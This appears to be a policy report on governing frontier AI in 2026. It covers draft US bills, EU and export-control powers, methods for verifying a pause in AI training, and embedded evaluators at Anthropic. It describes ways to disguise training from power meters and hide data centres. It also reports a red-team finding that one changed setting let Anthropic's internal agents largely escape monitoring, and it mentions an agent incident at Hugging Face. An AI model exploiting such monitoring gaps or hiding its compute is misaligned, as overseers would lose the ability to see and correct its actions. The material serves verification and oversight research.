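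Both texts clearly allow a block only in the last row. By then the group already has its instructions, and taking X off the market would not change that.

The word "imminent" limits the power more than the figures for deaths and damage do. If an AI system created a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people, it would cause 10,000 deaths a year on average. That is 200 times the threshold of 50, yet on most days no attack would be imminent. Frontier AI risks are often like this, because a new ability raises the chance of a disaster long before anyone can know when it would happen or who would cause it.

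The draft would also have been of little use in the Hugging Face case. That attack probably fell below both thresholds, so Commerce would have had to show that a far worse one was about to happen.

### The dispute over the draft

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the rules for evaluators. Evaluators would register with Commerce, certify their own fitness and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. He argued that without licences or standards, they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had described the same danger in June and proposed ratings and random assignment to prevent it.

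The draft's provisions on state law were the most contentious. The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order restricting frontier development would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

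In its June framework, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. The October draft doesn't meet that condition. Hashim points out that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. But he thinks it improves on the main bill then before Congress in its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research.

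Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law so that states keep an important role in setting evaluator standards and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. He said the draft left out Anthropic's ideas on pacing because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them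 into law.

Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the other side. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. The provisional order in Anthropic's June framework would come close to this. If such an order lasted 14 days unless a court extended it, a wrongly accused company would lose two weeks of sales, but a dangerous model would be out of use while the judge read the evidence.

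Amodei distanced himself from the draft in December, saying that it went too far in overriding state law and that he had not read it. That makes it weaker evidence of what he personally wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to accept, because the company sent it to congressional offices and its spokesperson defended it. When a leading developer offers a bill as a starting point, that bill also tends to limit what legislators ask for.

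### Powers that governments already have

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry systemic risk, so its strictest duties start at the same level of compute as Anthropic's framework.

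Like the framework, the Act mostly covers what reaches the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, so it evidently hopes the Act does apply. If the lawyers are right, the EU could keep a finished model off its market but could not stop a company from training the next one. The power to close a large market would still give the EU some leverage, because a developer would hesitate to spend heavily on a model it could not sell there.

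The United States used a much blunter power two days after Anthropic published its framework. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to get US approval before letting foreign nationals use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented, because the order applied to merely using a model. Anthropic then blocked both models for every user, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

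The episode shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in days without a new law. But the order applied only to Anthropic, did not stop it from training more models, and came without a public explanation. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, called the order's justifications questionable and argued that Congress should pass a proper framework. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who are critics of Anthropic's own policies, warn in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* that unexplained orders will make companies hold back new models. Mowshowitz thinks the order permanently damaged relations with US allies, whose cooperation an international pause would need.

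Anthropic also had an older reason to fear political abuse. EFF, a digital-rights group, writes that the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one under another law in September. Mowshowitz suspects that the October draft reflects this history, and that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Both fears are reasonable, but the draft mainly protects companies against enforcement aimed at them.

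### The bills in Congress

Critics measured Anthropic's draft against the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. According to CFO Dive, the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model's development as well as its deployment if it found in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" appears in this bill too, but officials would make the finding themselves, without first having to persuade a judge.

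The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act still overrode state laws on frontier AI. By December, Trahan had revised it and two competing bills had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws.

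| Measure | Who decides | Ground for a block | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious risk | Access to the EU market |
| Export control order of June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Control of sensitive technology | Use by foreign nationals |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development and deployment |
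| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | The model lacks approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce | The model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Release; perhaps also fully automated AI research |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft, which lets a model stay on the market until the government wins in court. The Act's licensing system keeps a model off the market until the developer obtains approval. A slow regulator therefore harms the public most under Anthropic's draft and the developer most under the MONITOR Act.

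The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to what a pause requires. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as sufficient to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company could owe large damages for an incident like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody had blocked the model.

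The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Department could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

None of these bills is law. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Even the SAFE AI Act would bind only companies within reach of US law. It could give the United States a way to keep its side of an international agreement, but other countries with frontier developers would need comparable laws.

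### The charge that rules protect the leaders

Some opponents think companies such as Anthropic want regulation because it will hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner repeated the charge in May 2026 and called such rules a significant barrier to entry.

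The economic argument is sound but incomplete. If testing, audits and security cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this objection, since start-ups below them would not bear these costs. The burden would fall most heavily on companies just large enough to be covered, which include the most likely challengers to the leaders.

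Safety advocates have almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's draft required too little of Anthropic. The details of the October draft fit this complaint better, though both could be true of a company that wants rules strict enough to burden newcomers but mild enough for itself. Self-certified evaluators and a high bar for blocking would save money for any covered company and would hardly keep a newcomer out.

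OpenAI had published its own proposal first, on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is a blueprint for federal law based on the view that democratic governments must set the rules for the most capable systems. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint includes a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Two of the leading developers thus each gave Washington a complete framework within nine days, while legislators were still looking for their own approach.

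Companies know more than legislators about how their models work, so some of their advice is hard to replace. The risk of capture is greatest where a law lets companies define compliance, such as by choosing their evaluators or writing the safety standard that a model must meet. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and public deployment, and continued freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act broadly follows that request. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep more control over what counts as safe.

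## Checking chips, data centres and training runs

A government that orders its own companies to stop must also convince the other parties that they have stopped. In June Anthropic was pessimistic about this, partly because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. But larger runs are harder to hide, because one large enough to advance the frontier still needs a building full of expensive chips that give off a lot of heat.

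Verification requires more than detectability, because it must give the other parties good reason to believe that a party is complying when no one has detected a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is training in secret. Finding nothing should lower that estimate only to about 11% if its methods would catch half of all such runs, but to about 1% if they would catch 95%.

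Satellite images can reveal a data centre and the heat from its running chips, but not what the chips are computing, so they cannot verify a pause.

### Two plans for checking compute

Two reports set out most of the options. The first, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), draws on earlier research and conversations with experts. It covers how the United States and China could locate each other's AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and check that test results came from the right model. Scher and Thiergart published it more widely in 2025.

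For the second, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields from computer security to international relations. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and reduced verification to four questions:

1. Did the declared computing happen as described?
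2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have chips or data centres that they haven't declared?

A cheater will use whichever method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, the chance of catching a cheater is 40%.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions. If each independently caught half of all violations, three layers would catch 87.5% and six would catch about 98%. However, the layers are largely but not fully independent. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the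 same few employees stay loyal to the party that is cheating.

Both reports assume that any cheater would be a rich, determined state, and conclude that governments could verify an agreement but that most of the technical tools need years of development. They differ mainly in what they would rely on. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues want several overlapping methods that protect trade secrets, and they consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because a developer could spread one training run across several of them.

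### Declaring and counting chips

Each country would first declare where its AI chips are, how many it has and who owns them. Inspectors would visit the data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could have a register in under a year, and consider inspections technically feasible today. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into commercial data centres.

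Random sampling works well for detecting chips that go missing after a country declares them. Suppose a country declares 5 million chips and then secretly moves 3,200 of them. Inspectors who checked 4,700 of the declared chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. However, this method would not detect chips that the country never declared.

New chips are the easier part of that problem, because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If inspectors lost track of a factory's output, the parties could stop production there.

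Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which has published an *AI Chip Owners Explorer* since April 2026. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace many of the others, which would leave perhaps a million untraced. If those were all as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. But a million H100s in one place would draw more than a gigawatt, so a cheat could hide only a small fraction of the chips at a single site.

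Servers in known places could also check where chips are by sending each one a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone cheating could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

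Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a state were at least two years away. They suggested instead fitting existing chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a small secure processor, which would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. Catching smuggled chips gives governments a second reason to pay for such work. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a leading proposal for doing this.

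### Finding data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Among US commercial buildings of more than 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At about 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

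The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source project, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is limited evidence, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records help in the same way, because a data centre draws nearly constant power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and they are hard to pick out from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

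All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

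Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips rather than depending on searches for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that the success of verification depends on the search, because inspectors otherwise monitor only what a country chooses to show. The search matters most in the first months of an agreement, because if chip tracking works after that, a hidden site gets no new chips and its old ones gradually fail or become outdated.

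### Confirming what declared chips are doing

In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The data centre's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips used to answer customers' questions don't produce this regular pattern.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts and tested it on five-minute samples from simulated data centres. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs and raised a false alarm 1% of the time. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of samples, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same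 result. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 193 to 367 days on the same chips.

The meter could sit on the cable that feeds the building, so inspectors would not have to trust the operator's equipment. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. Even at their daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 500 data centres would produce about 180 false alarms a year, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

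Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could recognise training from power use when a state was trying to disguise it. The new results weaken that doubt. But they also want verification to make a forbidden run more than a hundred times slower, and this disguise makes it less than four times slower, so power meters would have to be used alongside other methods.

A second approach records the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that stores a timed fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors later pick some periods at random, and the operator has to show that the jobs it declared match the stored fingerprints, for example by running those jobs again on a separate computer. An operator that had trained a model in secret would have no legitimate job that produced the same traffic.

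This is difficult because it needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak trade secrets, and because AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that taps the network and repeats the calculations on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

Inspectors would also have to add up the computing time they could not explain across all data centres. A data centre with 30,000 H100s can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors account for 90% of that, the other 10% is about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Ten such data centres would leave about 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained.

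Scher and Thiergart particularly like a method that makes large training runs impractical, so that inspectors don't have to recognise them. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could still carry answers to customers, which are short pieces of text, but groups training a model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model. For a model made of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. A connection of one megabyte a second could carry about 250,000 pieces of text a second, but would need 23 days for one exchange. Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only minor changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

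Finally, chips could keep secure logs of their work. Several manufacturers already sell chips that can run an agreed program on data that neither side can read, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests on them with Anthropic. This could eventually be the most precise method, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
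|---|---|---|---|
| Register, inspections and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Usable now; register in under a year | Says nothing about undeclared chips |
| Tracking from the factory | New chips reach registered data centres | Feasible now if a few companies and governments cooperate | Misses chips already sold |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | At least two years for secure new chips; two to three to refit old ones | Theft of the secret key |
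| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres exist | In use now | Small or disguised sites |
| Power meters | A large, ordinary training run at a known site | Tested in simulation | Disguise, and other work that looks similar |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Declared jobs match what the chips did | Small pilot | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Large training runs are impractical | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Training methods that communicate less |
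| Secure logs inside chips | Exactly what each chip ran | Early versions on sale | Probably open to hacking by states |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) still describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

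A pause that began now would have to use cruder methods. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre has no power, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them restart. Such tools would therefore make a pause less disruptive as well as easier to trust. Without them, companies might have to stop serving customers to prove that they had stopped training.

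### How large a hidden run would be

The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the number of seconds it lasts and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice training uses only some 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, the sum is

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The same run would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts if it were spread over a year.

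Newer chips need less power for the same work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia's B300 accounted for most of the company's AI revenue. The table below assumes that a B300 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | B300s for 100 days | B300s for a year |
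|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 (0.4 MW) | 120 (0.2 MW) | 32 (0.06 MW) |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 (4 MW) | 1,200 (2.3 MW) | 320 (0.6 MW) |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 (40 MW) | 11,600 (23 MW) | 3,200 (6 MW) |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 (405 MW) | 116,000 (230 MW) | 32,000 (63 MW) |

A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP draws just over 10 megawatts on H100s, the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but less than that on B300s. Training with less precise arithmetic could roughly halve the B300 figures again. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP draws well over 10 megawatts even when it takes a year.

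However, a slow run gives inspectors more time to find it. If informants and intelligence agencies together had a 2% chance of discovering a run each week, they would catch a 100-day run 25% of the time and a year-long run 65% of the time. The cheat would also have to wait a year for the model.

Anthropic's remark about silos is therefore fair for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and below, but much less fair for the largest runs. A high compute limit is easier to check than a low one and restricts less, but better algorithms soon make it too loose.

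*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, sets a low threshold. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Satellites could not find a site that draws only 0.4 megawatts, so the treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored data centre. Exceeding that limit would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had been used for.

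Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so the rule protects the ban well but does much less for the approval requirement. Under the treaty, inspectors would also have to track very small groups of chips, out of a world total that Epoch AI put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January.

### The comparison with the missile treaty

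Anthropic's precedent, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them travelled on trucks, which made them harder to find than missiles in silos.

Each government first declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Inspectors checked those declarations in the summer of 1988 and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

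Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20, so American inspectors checked what left the factory. These checks are the treaty's most useful lesson for AI chips, which also have permitted and forbidden uses and come from a handful of factories.

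Anthropic says that such systems took decades to build. The treaty itself took less time. Formal talks began in 1981, the two leaders signed in December 1987, and inspections started in July 1988. But both countries had been watching each other by satellite since the 1960s and had signed their first arms limits in 1972. AI governance has no comparable history, although it would not need to repeat every step.

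Other features of the missile treaty are harder to apply to AI. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. A pause that let chips go on serving customers would have no such simple test, though a complete shutdown would come closer. Inspectors could also count missiles without learning how to build them, but checking a training run may reveal the company's most valuable secrets. There are also thousands of times more AI chips than there were missiles. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, concluded from Anthropic's own caveats that the history of arms control is an inadequate model.

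Governments that cannot agree on inspections may ban only what they can detect without them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 the two countries disagreed only on how many inspections a complete test ban should allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on only the largest training runs. Governments could agree to it sooner, but companies could keep making progress with smaller runs.

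The missile treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but its ban stayed in force. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The two governments argued for five years without settling it, and the United States formally withdrew in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles.

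## Checking research and conduct inside AI companies

A company could pass every check on its chips and still improve the data and methods for its next model. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could verify a ban on such work.

Much of this research needs little equipment. Scher cites Barnett's (2025) analysis of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computing in under four days. They would draw about 11 kilowatts, around a thousandth of what satellites can reliably detect. The draft treaty that Scher helped write sets a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, which would leave room for this half of the work.

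Large experiments are easier to detect than small ones. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group with a few chips could collect promising ideas without knowing which of them work at scale. But it is unclear how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research, or how much progress a pause would stop if it restricted only chips.

### Who would do the forbidden research

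Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with secret data centres, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics with few resources. The number of relevant people could range from a few thousand, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable, which is few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

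Scher guesses that if the agreement made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If the rate of improvement fell in proportion, efficiency would grow by at most 12% a year instead of tripling. A fixed cap on compute would then take at least 21 years to become ten times weaker, instead of about two.

That estimate depends on people fearing prison, but AI systems do a growing share of the research. Anyone can copy these systems, and they are harder to find than human experts. They also reduce the number of people who could expose a secret project. If each person who knows of a project has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 people and many AI systems would have only an 18% chance. Scher thinks inspectors would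 have one advantage, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

### Informants, interviews and records

Scher lists 28 possible measures and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work rank highest for secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A share of a fine is little use when the offender is a government, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

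Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already can at chemical plants. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors but discourage anyone from accusing that government. Lie detectors would add little at present. If 10 researchers in 10,000 were breaking the rules, a test that caught 80% of offenders and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 8 offenders and about 1,000 innocent people.

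International search warrants would go further. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one, which suggests that governments find such a strong power hard to use.

Companies that openly do related work would face more routine checks.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
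|---|---|---|
| Full-time inspectors inside the company | Resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | A few people cannot follow every experiment |
| Research plans registered in advance | Review of clinical trials | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Records that inspectors can demand | Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than inspectors on site would gather |
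| Signed statements from at least five employees | Executives' certification of US company accounts | Useless against a highly competent cheat |
| AI review of the company's code | Automated searches for bugs | Somebody must ensure that the AI sees all the code and that nobody can trick it |
| Screening the work that AI models do | Companies' own misuse filters | Disguised requests; chips that nobody monitors |
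| A list of models that chips may run | Copy protection for films and software | Copy protection has a poor record |

Scher expects the automated checks to work best here. An AI reviewer could report that a piece of code contains a forbidden training method without showing the code to a foreign inspector. Scher also recommends reviewing every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group that found a better method using a few chips would want to use it on a large cluster, where the review would expose the group.

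Governments could also try to prevent companies from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. This rule would come too late for companies whose models already write most of their code. Scher worries most about a secret data centre running such models, because the project would need chips but hardly any human experts.

Scher leaves open which research to forbid and who would inspect for violations, and is unsure how easy verification would be. Inspectors can hardly look for violations until someone has defined what is forbidden.

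### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has begun to introduce one of these measures, inspectors inside the company. In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

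*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how that model works. A US regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. These staff work for the government, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, work at the company by invitation.

A trial in March had shown why it helps to have evaluators working inside the company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The employee also found another flaw, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)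 adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and holding no equity in Anthropic.

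The funding is less independent. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it will be evaluating a supplier it relies on. METR is more financially independent because it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the evaluation summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

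Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Charnock and colleagues summarise Amodei's September terms as letting the company remove commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or third-party material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rule for METR's November assessment of research speed was broader. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

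### What evaluators could certify to a rival

Evaluators with this access could answer narrow factual questions fairly well, such as whether Anthropic has started pre-training its next model, whether researchers used a new model before its 14-day wait had ended, or how much compute went to capabilities research. Charnock and colleagues list checking pacing commitments as a possible future use of embedded evaluators, because it requires access to internal records and to the staff who carry out the commitments.

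Judging whether a model is safe enough is much harder than checking whether a company has paused. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate the risk and publish their evidence. Her objection applies less to a specific claim such as "we have trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP since January". Evaluators could therefore confirm a pause long before they could say with much confidence that it was safe to resume.

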